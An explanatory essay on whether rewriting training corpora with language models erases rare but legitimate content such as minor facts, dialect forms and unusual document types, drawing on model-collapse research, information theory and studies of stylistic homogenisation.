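# Whether rewriting training data with a language model erases rare but legitimate content

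## What rewriting a corpus means and how rare content can be lost

A training corpus is the collection of text from which a language model learns. During training, the model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next word in the corpus. Most of what it later gets right about dates, people, spelling or slang comes from this text. Early corpora consisted of books and Wikipedia articles. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers moved on to hundreds of gigabytes of web pages, then to collections covering most of the crawlable web, and now, as that supply levels off, to text that another language model has reworked.

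To rewrite a corpus, a developer passes each document in the source corpus, the collection of original texts, through a language model, the rewriter. The new versions form the rewritten corpus. Another model, the trained model, then learns from the source corpus, the rewritten corpus or a mixture of them. The worry is that the rewriter makes unusual text more like its own typical output, so that minor facts, dialects and odd but valid documents disappear while average test scores do not fall.

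Developers rewrite training data on a large scale. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model trained on 25 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For this model, NVIDIA applied five rewriting instructions to its second-best tier of web pages, drawn from 110 snapshots of the public web archive Common Crawl, and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA also had a model revise English Wikipedia articles for clarity and formatting. Other developers reuse rewritten text like this. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web data came mostly from NVIDIA's released collections. Its developers repeated the top-quality and rewritten portions several times in training and left out the large medium-quality pools. One company's choice of rewriter and instructions can therefore affect other developers' models.

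### Why developers rewrite, and how a pass works

Privacy is one reason to rewrite text rather than delete it. If a mail thread contains one phone number and forty lines of useful explanation, deleting the thread loses both, while a rewriter can replace the number and keep the explanation. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, make this argument for the large amount of user-written text that search engines never index. They extend it to toxic posts, which can contain facts worth learning as well as abuse.

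Other developers rewrite because web text is badly written or badly laid out. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) also pointed out in *Rephrasing the Web* that the web has little text in question-and-answer form, although answering questions is a main use of language models. Both complaints reflect a shortage of good human text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* that the computing power available for training has grown much faster than the stock of such text. Repeating the same pages brings diminishing returns, but rewriting can present one page in several forms, so that the trained model learns more from it than from plain repetition. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) bases its method on this idea.

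In a single pass, a program splits the source corpus into documents or passages, gives each one to the rewriter with an instruction, and stores the output. The rewriter is usually an instruction-tuned model, meaning one further trained to follow requests. Maini and colleagues asked theirs for a paraphrase "in high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". They limited each example to 300 tokens because longer passages often lost information when rewritten.

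Instructions vary a lot in how much the rewriter must preserve. *KItCAT* (2026) reproduces one that requires a paraphrase of about the original length, with no facts removed. Niklaus and colleagues instead told their rewriters to turn any page they were given into a list of frequently asked questions, a table, a tutorial or a mathematical word problem.

A language model instructed to keep everything in a text may still drop some of it. It writes one token at a time, favouring continuations that its training made likely, so its output tends to drift toward what is typical for that kind of text. Length is a rough indicator of how much is lost. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source corpus averaged 1,243. A 1,024-token cap on the output accounts for some of that gap, and the shorter texts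 may have lost only padding.

The drift is easier to see in a medical experiment outside corpus-building. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had language models rewrite patients' accounts of their illness before answering questions about them. The models shortened one set of narratives from an average of 261 words to 174 and another from 301 to 167, close to the length of a clinician's summary. They also added details that a clinical case description normally includes.

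### The tail and legitimate content

The tail of a corpus consists of the many facts, forms and kinds of document that each appear rarely in it. Each matters little to the corpus as a whole, but together they can make up much of its variety.

Content is legitimate if the stated purpose of the rewriting gives no reason to remove it. For example, *RePro* (2025) reproduces a web page that lists five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915, including a count of the Indian dead. An advertising label and a block of metadata left by the web crawler surround the list. Cleaning up the page justifies removing the label and the metadata but not the count, so the count is legitimate content.

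Three kinds of rare content come up again and again in what follows.

The clearest example of rare content that rewriting can lose is a minor fact in a long article. An encyclopedia entry on a literary prize may include a table of winners in which one row is the only place in the corpus that names the 1931 winner. A fluent rewrite can describe the prize accurately but omit that row. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, call such a unit an atomic fact, which they define as a minimal assertion that a checker can verify against a particular stretch of the source.

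Dialect forms are harder to judge. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working now. A model rewriting text into encyclopedic English may well change it to "she is working", which loses the dialect form and changes the meaning. A rewrite meant to remove private information should not make that change. If the developer wants everything in standard English, losing the form is intended, but that doesn't justify changing the meaning.

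Rewriting can also erase unusual types of document, such as a ship's log, a knitting pattern or a list of field names in one parish. A ship's log rewritten as a tutorial or a word problem may keep every position and wind speed but lose the form of a log. A model trained only on the rewritten version would have no example of that form.

### The formal picture

Write p(x) for the probability of drawing document x from the source corpus, and g(y|x) for the probability that the rewriter, given x, produces the new document y. The distribution of the rewritten corpus is then

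q(y) = Σₓ p(x) g(y|x).

The frequency of a text y after rewriting is the sum, over all source documents, of each document's frequency times the probability that the rewriter turns it into y. Content is lost when different sources merge into the same output. If the rewriter turns both "she be working" and "she is working" into "she is working", the second sentence gets the combined probability of both and the first drops to zero. The two sources can't be told apart from the rewritten corpus alone.

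Jiang and colleagues look for a rewriter whose output meets a criterion, such as "contains no private data", while staying as close as possible to the original under some measure of distance. This protects legitimate content only if removing that content increases the measured distance. If the measure compares the general topic of two texts, removing a date will barely change the distance.

The other common way to generate text with a model is to give it a general prompt with no source document. The output then follows a distribution r(y) that depends only on the prompt and the weights. A kind of document that makes up one billionth of the web appears in such samples only if the model gives it some probability, and the samples are biased toward the patterns most frequent in the model's training data. Repeated training on such samples is the usual setting for model collapse, the degradation,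 including loss of the tail, that appears when successive generations of models are trained on model output. A rewriting pass, by contrast, processes every source document, however rare. The bias toward frequent patterns remains, but it now affects what g(y|x) keeps from each document.

Developers can also limit the damage by training on a mixture of rewritten and original text. If a share λ of the training text comes from the source corpus, the mixture is λp + (1 − λ)q, and a document with probability p(x) in the source has probability at least λp(x) in the mixture. With the one-to-one mixture that Maini and colleagues used, a rare document's share of the training text falls by at most half.

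### Why processing cannot add information about the source

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a ceiling on what any rewriter can do. Let S stand for whatever lies behind a document (the events it reports, the way its author speaks), X for the document and Y for the rewrite. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the rewriter's only access to S runs through X, then

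I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X).

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the inequality for every transformation, random or not. The proof is short, and Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set it out in a few lines. Count the information that X and Y jointly carry about S in two orders. Starting with X, the rewrite adds nothing, because it came from X alone. Starting with Y, the original may still add something. The two totals must agree, so

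I(S;Y) = I(S;X) − I(S;X|Y).

The last term, the loss, is the information in the original that a reader cannot recover from the rewrite. It is zero whenever the reader could reconstruct the original, so changing the wording does not by itself destroy information, but dropping or merging content does.

The assumption about access needs care because a rewriter also brings its own knowledge. Li and colleagues treat a fixed teacher model as an outside signal that can add information missing from the data. For example, some rewriters added the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to the Gallipoli page, which had not mentioned it.

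But the outside knowledge a rewriter brings mostly adds to what is already common. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's ability to answer a factual question depends on how many of its training documents relate to the question. A rewriter can therefore supply the famous assassination from its weights far more easily than it can restore the winner for 1931.

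Another objection, from Finzi and colleagues, is that the inequality describes an observer with unlimited computing power, while real models learn with a limited amount. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman starting from only the rules of the game, although by classical measures those rules already contained all the information. Similarly, a model may learn more from a clear rewrite than from a muddled original, which explains how rewriting can raise test scores without violating the inequality. But if a rewrite omits a date and the remaining text doesn't determine it, no amount of computation can recover it.

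### How often a fact survives

Suppose that each rewrite independently keeps a given fact with probability 0.75, close to the 73 percent that Wang and colleagues measured for one rewriting method on Wikipedia articles. A fact stated in k documents disappears from the rewritten corpus only if all k rewrites drop it, which has probability 0.25ᵏ. That is 25 percent for a fact found in one document, 6.25 percent for two, and about 0.1 percent for five. Rare facts are therefore much more likely to disappear than common ones, even though the rewriter is equally likely to drop any statement.

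The calculation assumes that the omissions are independent, which is doubtful. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of 13 models, had each model summarise the same document five times at each of several lengths. The runs largely kept and dropped the same claims, with agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Models from different companies also broadly agreed with one another, so a second rewriter may not keep what the first one drops. Summaries have to omit content, unlike full-length rewrites, but Wang and colleagues found a pattern in rewriting too, with the missing facts clustered among table rows, exact dates, and people or places that an article mentions only in passing.

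In every column of the table, the average chance of keeping a fact is 0.75. The columns differ only in how much that chance varies from fact to fact.

| Documents stating the fact | Every fact kept with probability 0.75 | Half the facts at 0.95, half at 0.55 | Three quarters always kept, one quarter never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% lost | 25% lost | 25% lost |
| 2 | 6.25% lost | 10.25% lost | 25% lost |
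| 5 | 0.1% lost | 0.9% lost | 25% lost |

If the average omission rate is held fixed, uneven omission can only make facts stated more than once more likely to be lost. In the last column, repetition gives no protection. If the rewriter always drops table rows, a fact that appears only in table rows is lost no matter how many tables contain it.

### Missing from the corpus, or unknown to the model

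Whether a rewritten corpus has lost content is a separate question from whether a model trained on it knows less. Researchers answer the first by comparing texts, but the second requires training a model and testing it. A common measure for comparing texts is fact coverage, the share of a source document's facts that a reader could still recover exactly from the rewritten version. Published studies often conflate the two questions, though Wang and colleagues state that a fact's presence in the corpus does not guarantee that the model stores or retrieves it.

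Whether a fact remains in the corpus does not fully determine whether a model learns it. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that added or removed training documents about particular facts. Additions generally promoted learning and removals generally suppressed it, but adding documents did not guarantee that the model learned the fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. The number of relevant documents also affects what a model learns, so a model can grow weaker on a fact that never left the corpus. At a survival rate of 0.75, a fact stated in five documents will almost certainly remain after one pass, but on average in fewer than four of them. Rewriting each document several times can offset this loss, because it multiplies the statements of whatever survives.

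Roberts and colleagues found that a model trained partly on rewrites predicted dialect better than one trained only on natural text, which counts against the simplest version of the worry. They trained one large model on natural text alone and another on a mixture with 32 percent rewrites, all of them mathematical expositions, question lists, tables or tutorials. They then measured how well each predicted TwitterAAE, a set of tweets that linguists assembled to study African American English. The model trained on the mixture scored 2.453 bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and the model trained on natural text alone scored 2.591.

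Those four formats don't suggest that the rewrites contained much dialect. The gain may come partly from the rewriter's broader training data. Because 68 percent of the mixture was still original text, the comparison doesn't show what rewrites alone would do. The score is also an average over whole tweets, so it could improve even if the model got worse at a rare construction such as the habitual "be".

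## Models trained on their own output for several generations

The fear that machine-written training text erases rare content comes mostly from experiments that train a series of models. The first model learns from human text and generates a new dataset, the second learns from that dataset and generates another, and so on. The best-known account of the results is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*.

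They called the result model collapse and described two stages. In the early stage, the models lose the tail of the original data. In the late stage, their output covers a narrow range and bears little resemblance to that data. They were concerned that once language models had written much of the open web, developers could hardly avoid training on the output of earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, collected some of the press coverage that followed, including a *Wall Street Journal* comparison to inbreeding.

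Rewriting a corpus once differs from training successive models on their own output, so findings about the repeated process apply only partly. Separating the causes of the loss of rare content helps show which findings apply.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues named three sources of error. The main one is that every dataset is finite, so some rare things are missing from it by chance. Another is that a model may be too simple for its data. If the data form two separate clusters and the model can only fit one bell curve, it will put much of its probability in the gap between them, where there is no data. The third is imperfect training. Even a large enough model with unlimited data can learn the wrong probabilities, because the learning procedure favours some solutions over others. These errors compound over generations because each model is trained on its predecessor's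 mistakes.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They trained the model further on the real articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, showed the model each block and had it write the next 64 tokens. They trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They repeated the cycle for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

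Each generation's score was its perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text; a value of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The original model scored 115 before training on the original data and 34 afterwards. Later generations trained without any original data scored 20 to 28 points worse than 34. When each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original data, the degradation was minor. The retained data may not explain the whole difference, because the models without it trained for five passes over their data and the models with it trained for ten.

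The output got much worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but recognisable paragraph on church architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition like this is a common fault of small models, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising it, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

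They also measured how probable the text of later models was under the first model. Over the generations, more of the text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned very high probability, but a long tail of very unlikely sequences also appeared. These were new errors that the first model would never have produced, and they restored none of the rare content of the original articles. A corpus can therefore look varied by some statistical measure even after its original rare content has gone.

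### How sampling loses rare items

The effect of finite samples is easy to calculate. Suppose that an item, such as a fact or a turn of phrase, has probability p of appearing in any one document that a model generates. One document lacks it with probability 1 − p, so n independent documents all lack it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If each document a model generates has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a rare item, the item should appear once on average in 10,000 documents. But the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 percent.

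In the simplest model of the loop, the next generation estimates each item's probability by counting. An item with a count of zero gets probability zero and can never return. An item that appears twice will appear twice on average in the next generation, but its frequency drifts up or down by chance in every round, so it can still disappear later. Shumailov and colleagues proved that this process always ends with a single item filling the whole dataset. The chance that a given item is the last one left equals its original probability, so an item that starts at 0.01 percent eventually disappears with probability 99.99 percent.

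"Eventually" may be a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long. The problem resembles the extinction of surnames: each occurrence of an item leaves on average one copy in the next generation, but it may leave none or several, and the item dies out when no line of descent is left. For an item that occurs λ times in the original dataset, the chance of losing it within k rounds is approximately

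e^(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ).

The value of gₖ always lies between 1/k and 3/k. The formula gives the following chances of loss.

| Occurrences in the original dataset | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | practically none | practically none | practically none |

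The number of rounds needed to forget an item is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred. Suresh and colleagues concluded that a language model close to this ideal would take very many rounds to forget reasonably frequent words and phrases. But the first round alone does serious damage to items that occur once.

Generating more text each round also slows the loss. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treated the loop as a random walk in which larger datasets mean smaller steps. In their simplest example, each generation estimates the average of a bell curve from the previous generation's output. If the datasets double in size every round, the error never exceeds twice what the original data alone would give. In general, datasets must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the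 estimates consistently err in one direction.

This analysis assumes an idealised model that only counts. Real language models give some probability to sentences they have never seen, so content that disappears from the training data can still reappear. They also have consistent biases, which the counting model lacks.

### Variety in the words, the grammar and the meaning

Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is little help in identifying the kinds of variety that disappear. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop for six generations with a larger model, OPT-350M, and measured variety directly. Their models summarised news articles, completed scientific abstracts from a title and first sentence, and wrote stories from short prompts.

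They measured lexical diversity in several ways, including the share of three-word sequences in the output that are distinct. For syntactic diversity, they parsed each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and computed the average distance between the trees. For semantic diversity, they converted sentences into vectors that represent meaning and computed the average distance between the vectors. The table shows the scores, as percentages, for the human texts and for the output of the first and sixth models.

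| Task | Distinct three-word sequences | Syntactic diversity | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Words and grammar lost far more variety than meaning did. But stable semantic scores are only weak evidence that minor facts survived, because the score is an average distance between sentences and can stay the same even if the articles lose many dates and names.

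Much of the loss that people attribute to recursion occurred in the first step of each row, when the model had learned only from human text. For stories, distinct three-word sequences fell by 32 points in total, and the first generation accounts for 26.4 of those points, or more than four fifths. The share is about 59 percent for abstracts and about 40 percent for news summaries.

News summaries had the smallest first drop, even though Guo and colleagues used their most restrictive output settings for them, which made the model choose almost only its most likely words. A news article of about 386 tokens determines much of what a 28-token summary can contain, whereas a 30-token story prompt leaves nearly everything to the model. This suggests that working from a source text, as a rewriter does, helps preserve variety, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

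Guo and colleagues tested two common remedies in variations of the story experiment. In one, before training the next model, they discarded the 20 percent of generated texts that a classifier rated as least acceptable English. This made the decline considerably worse, presumably because such a filter tends to keep ordinary sentences. In the other, they added human stories that had not been used to train any earlier model, in an amount equal to a tenth of the full human dataset each generation. This helped only slightly.

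### What a cut tail does to learning from more data

Developers usually expect a model's error to fall as a power of the amount of training data, a regularity called a scaling law. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to this law when the added data have lost their tail of rare content.

Their basic model ranks items from most to least common and gives the item of rank i a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. The learner gets an item right if it occurred in its training data and wrong otherwise. With T examples of original data, its error shrinks in proportion to T^(−(β−1)/β). For β = 1.5 the exponent is one third, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

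Now let the training data come from a generator that never produces anything beyond rank k. The error becomes, up to constant factors,

T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the items beyond the cut hold about 2.4 percent of the total probability. The learner's accuracy therefore cannot exceed 97.6 percent, even with billions of generated examples. An average test score would be only slightly lower, although the learner has learned nothing about any item past the thousandth.

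Each further generation adds another error term of the same size. *A Tale of Tails* also proves that adding original data drawn only from the missing tail repairs the loss only if that data begins almost exactly at the cut. Data that start at twice the cut-off rank leave a gap, and the items in the gap hold enough probability to keep the error near its old floor. Adding only the rarest documents would therefore not fix a corpus that has also lost moderately rare ones.

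In this account, the tail can disappear because samples are finite or because of how developers have models choose their words. The second cause matters more for rewriting. Under a common setting called top-p sampling, with p at 0.9, the program keeps only the most likely next tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. The other tokens have no chance of appearing, however much text the model writes. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. In the ranking above, with β = 1.5, a temperature of 0.9 makes the thousandth item about three times rarer relative to the first.

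Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with both of these settings at 0.9. They gave the model 96 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, had it generate the next 32, and trained its successor on those 32. The first generated dataset was useful only up to a point, and the second was much less useful. When they replaced a random 2 percent of the generated data with original text, the error stalled for a while and then began falling again. The theory predicts this stall. If a fraction π of the data is original, the error starts falling again once the dataset is about 1/π times as large as it was when the stall began, or 50 times for 2 percent. The theory does not guarantee a full recovery for ordinary text, which has no single correct continuation.

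*SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a way to detect synthetic text in a corpus. Drawing on this work, it recommends that a detector examine the tail of the distribution rather than the average, because recursive training cuts off the tail instead of thinning everything evenly.

### Keeping the old data

Most of these experiments discarded each dataset after one use. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new text on the web adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared two setups. In one, each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, and in the other it was added to the original stories and all earlier output.

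The score was cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. A 9-million-parameter model started at 1.82. With replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, it was 1.74 at the fourth generation, slightly better than at the start. The larger models, up to about 126 million parameters, showed the same pattern. Since accumulation also means more data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. The loss still rose, to 2.18, so the amount of data alone does not explain the benefit.

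They also gave a proof for a simple case in which each generation fits a straight line to the previous one's output. With replacement, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, it is at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times as large, because the noise added in round i affects only a fraction 1/i of the pooled data. That noise therefore contributes 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum of these contributions is finite.

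The proof depends on the noise being random, so that it averages out. Experiments in the same paper show that the loss rises much more when the generator is biased in one direction. One experiment repeated the replacement loop at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the model choose its most likely words much more often. By the fourth generation the loss had risen by 4.00, about seven times the increase of 0.58 at the normal temperature of 1, though only the temperature differed. Accumulation still held the loss at 1.75 at the lower temperature.

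That is an average loss on stories originally written by a language model, so it is weak evidence about rare human text. An experiment with photographs of faces is more relevant to rare content. When data accumulated, the image generators still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce minor details such as glasses. They could still accurately reproduce a photograph of someone wearing glasses, so they had kept the ability to represent this rare feature but seldom used it without a prompt.

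Later theory supports adding original data in every round. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that a training loop with no outside data ends up repeating a single output forever. If every round includes a fixed share of fresh samples from the original source, however small, the datasets match that source on average in the long run, though each is noisier than a direct sample. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes keeping real human data in the corpus as the standard mitigation.

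### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In some papers the term means that the average error grows without limit, and in others that it grows at all. It can also mean that variety shrinks to nothing, that the tail disappears, that invented content appears or that additional data stop helping. The review shows how the same evidence can support opposite conclusions. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Rylan Schaeffer had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the review is not independent of them.

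*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theorem under which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the result on accumulation, because an error can stay below a fixed limit without continuing to fall.

The review's most useful distinction for rare content is between population risk, the average error over all real data, and tail risk, the average error over improbable data only. Tail risk can rise while population risk stays flat, and most of the reassuring results concern population risk. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios unrealistic because developers keep their old data and add to it, but they say the threats to improbable data are real.

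They also argue that the OPT-125m experiment does not show rare content disappearing. In the earlier version, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above its starting value, which they interpret as the appearance of invented content. This interpretation seems too generous, because the generated text did concentrate on sequences that the first model already found likely, as one would expect if rare content were disappearing. But nobody counted rare items before and after, so the experiment can't establish whether they disappeared.

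The number of items in a rare category can hold up even as its typical members disappear. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own output, using small pictures of clothing. Bags were the rare category, and some of the generated pictures were randomly distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The distortions had caused other items to be classified as bags and made the real bags less typical. By analogy, a corpus could contain as many documents labelled "dialect" as before but fewer that use the dialect's characteristic grammar.

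### Why bias is harder to fix than chance

Accumulating data works well against random noise but less well against a consistent preference. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) considered hospitals and banks that cannot share their records. Each one generates synthetic data and keeps the samples that most resemble its own limited collection. Qiao and colleagues proved for a simplified case that this selection drives variety to zero even if all earlier data stay in the pool. The decline is slow, following a power of the number of rounds.

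To see why, suppose that every model reproduces a rare form at three quarters of its frequency in the data it learned from. If we ignore chance, the form's frequency in the training data, as a share of its original frequency, changes as follows.

| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest output only | 6% | practically 0% |
| Original data plus all output so far | 59% | 34% |
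| Half original data, half newest output | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, the original data make up an ever smaller share of the pool, and the bias gradually dominates. In the third row, their share is fixed, which limits the loss. Keeping the original data in the pool is therefore not enough unless they remain a substantial share of the training text.

### What carries over to a single rewriting pass

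The sampling calculation largely does not apply to rewriting, because a rewriter receives every document in the source corpus. The chance of losing the name of the 1931 prize winner depends on how the rewriter treats the one document that contains it, not on the size of the corpus. The figure of 37 percent, the table of losses by round and the inevitable drift toward a single item therefore do not apply to a single pass of rewriting. Rewriting only a random sample of the documents can lose rare content by chance, but training on a random sample of the originals would cause the same loss.

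Errors don't compound in rewriting either, because the data is rewritten only once. If a rewriter keeps a rare form three quarters of the time, a single pass leaves the form at 75 percent of its original frequency, and mixing in an equal amount of original text raises that to 87.5 percent. Ten rounds of replacement at the same rate would leave about 6 percent.

Rewriting still favors probable wording, because top-p sampling and low temperatures work the same way whether a model is inventing a story or revising a web page. The temperature experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggests that this bias, rather than chance in sampling, can cause most of the damage. The results of Guo and colleagues also support this, since they measured a fall in variety in the first generation, after a single model had written only once.

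The preference has less effect when the source constrains the output more. A name that a model would almost never produce unprompted can become the most likely next word when it appears in the document being rewritten. Similarly, the face generators could copy glasses but rarely produced them on their own. A rewriter should therefore do best on content it can copy, such as names and numbers that the instruction tells it to keep. It should do worse where the instruction leaves it a choice, as with sentence structure, dialect, layout and the selection of minor details.

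In two ways, the OPT-125m experiment is closer to a rewriting pass than to the sampling theory that accompanies it. Each generation received every block of the original articles as a prompt, so it covered the whole source. The program also used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and looks for one with high overall probability, instead of drawing words at random. But the model had to write the 64 tokens after each block without seeing them, whereas a rewriter can see the text it is supposed to preserve. The loss of 20 to 28 points therefore mostly reflects how badly a small model guesses the continuation of an encyclopedia article, and is not a sound estimate of what rewriting destroys.

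The scaling result also applies to rewriting, with one difference. If a rewriter consistently drops a certain kind of content, the error of a model trained only on its output will reach a level that more rewrites of the same documents can't reduce. In the theory, only content below a certain frequency rank is lost, whereas a rewriter that drops table rows removes fairly common facts along with rare ones.

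The argument for accumulating data supports keeping original text, but not adding more rewrites. Random errors in ten rewrites of one page will partly cancel out, but a footnote that all ten omit is still missing. Keeping the original page in the training mixture keeps the footnote too.

The findings on selection apply whenever developers filter rewritten text for quality. A filter that scores fluent, conventional prose higher could discard the rewrites that best preserved an unusual original, adding to anything already lost in rewriting.

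A single rewriting pass can also become several without anyone planning it. If a developer trains a new rewriter on a rewritten corpus and uses it on the next corpus, models are again being trained on model output, with a consistent bias in every round. The same happens when a source corpus includes web pages generated by a language model. Repeatedly paraphrasing a text can also make its wording drift from the original, even if no model is trained on the results.

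## Human prose rewritten once and many times over

The models that Guo and colleagues trained lost variety while writing from short prompts. Research on writing assistants is closer to rewriting training data, because a model is given a finished human text and told to improve the wording while keeping the content. Most of these studies examine how AI changes people's writing, not training corpora, but the operation is the same. They are therefore good evidence of what a rewriter does to form when it is supposed to preserve content.

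### Style before and after one pass

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro each rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all published before ChatGPT's release. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or to correct its syntax and grammar. The researchers scored the complexity of each text before and after rewriting, then compared the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. A lower variance after rewriting means the texts have become more alike in complexity. Simplifying every text by the same amount would change the average but not the variance.

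Those two instructions were tested in twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. Variance fell by a statistically significant amount in ten of them, by 21 to 50 percent according to the paper. The largest drop, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit posts. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

A single complexity score doesn't show which features of the writing converged. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports 13 markers of style in personal narratives rewritten by models from three providers. Function words (such as "the" and "of") and first-person pronouns became rarer, while vocabulary diversity, punctuation and word length increased. Anyone who measured only vocabulary diversity, text by text, would therefore have concluded that rewriting adds variety.

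Rewriting made the texts more alike. Contractions became less common in transcripts of spoken oral history but slightly more common in written recollections that were already formal, as if the models were moving both toward one register. The written recollections changed least, Reddit stories changed more, and the oral-history transcripts changed most. This ordering matters for rare content because the texts least like a model's usual output were rewritten most heavily. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by about a third but didn't reverse them, and it limited what the models added more than what they removed.

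### Traces of the writer's first language

A more demanding test is whether software can still work out who wrote a text. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to guess an author's native language from the abstract of a research paper in English. The eight groups were American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These authors are fluent and their papers were peer reviewed, so the clues are mostly mild preferences, such as how often someone uses articles or subordinate clauses, rather than outright mistakes.

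Utami and Sasano then had language models rewrite the abstracts under three instructions, ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency, and ran the classifiers again. They never tested a classifier on text rewritten by the model it was built on. The table gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group's members that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that group that are correct. Random guessing among eight equal groups would score about 0.125.

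| Classifier | Rewriter | Abstracts up to 2015 | Abstracts from 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 | 0.726 → 0.372 | 0.620 → 0.410 |
| Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o | 0.726 → 0.462 | 0.620 → 0.396 |
| Gemma 3 | Qwen3-14B | 0.715 → 0.569 | 0.598 → 0.335 |
| Gemma 3 | GPT-4o | 0.715 → 0.528 | 0.598 → 0.400 |

The Qwen classifier recognised 56 percent of the older British abstracts before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11 percent afterwards. It still recognised American abstracts about as often as before, but only a third of the abstracts it labelled American after the rewrite were American. The Korean label showed a similar pattern, which is harder to explain as a drift toward American English. The rewrites may have moved toward a neutral academic register that the classifier associated with both labels.

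Utami and Sasano call their result an upper bound because, in practice, researchers use a model on only some passages. That caveat mostly doesn't apply to a training corpus, since a developer who rewrites one runs every document through the model.

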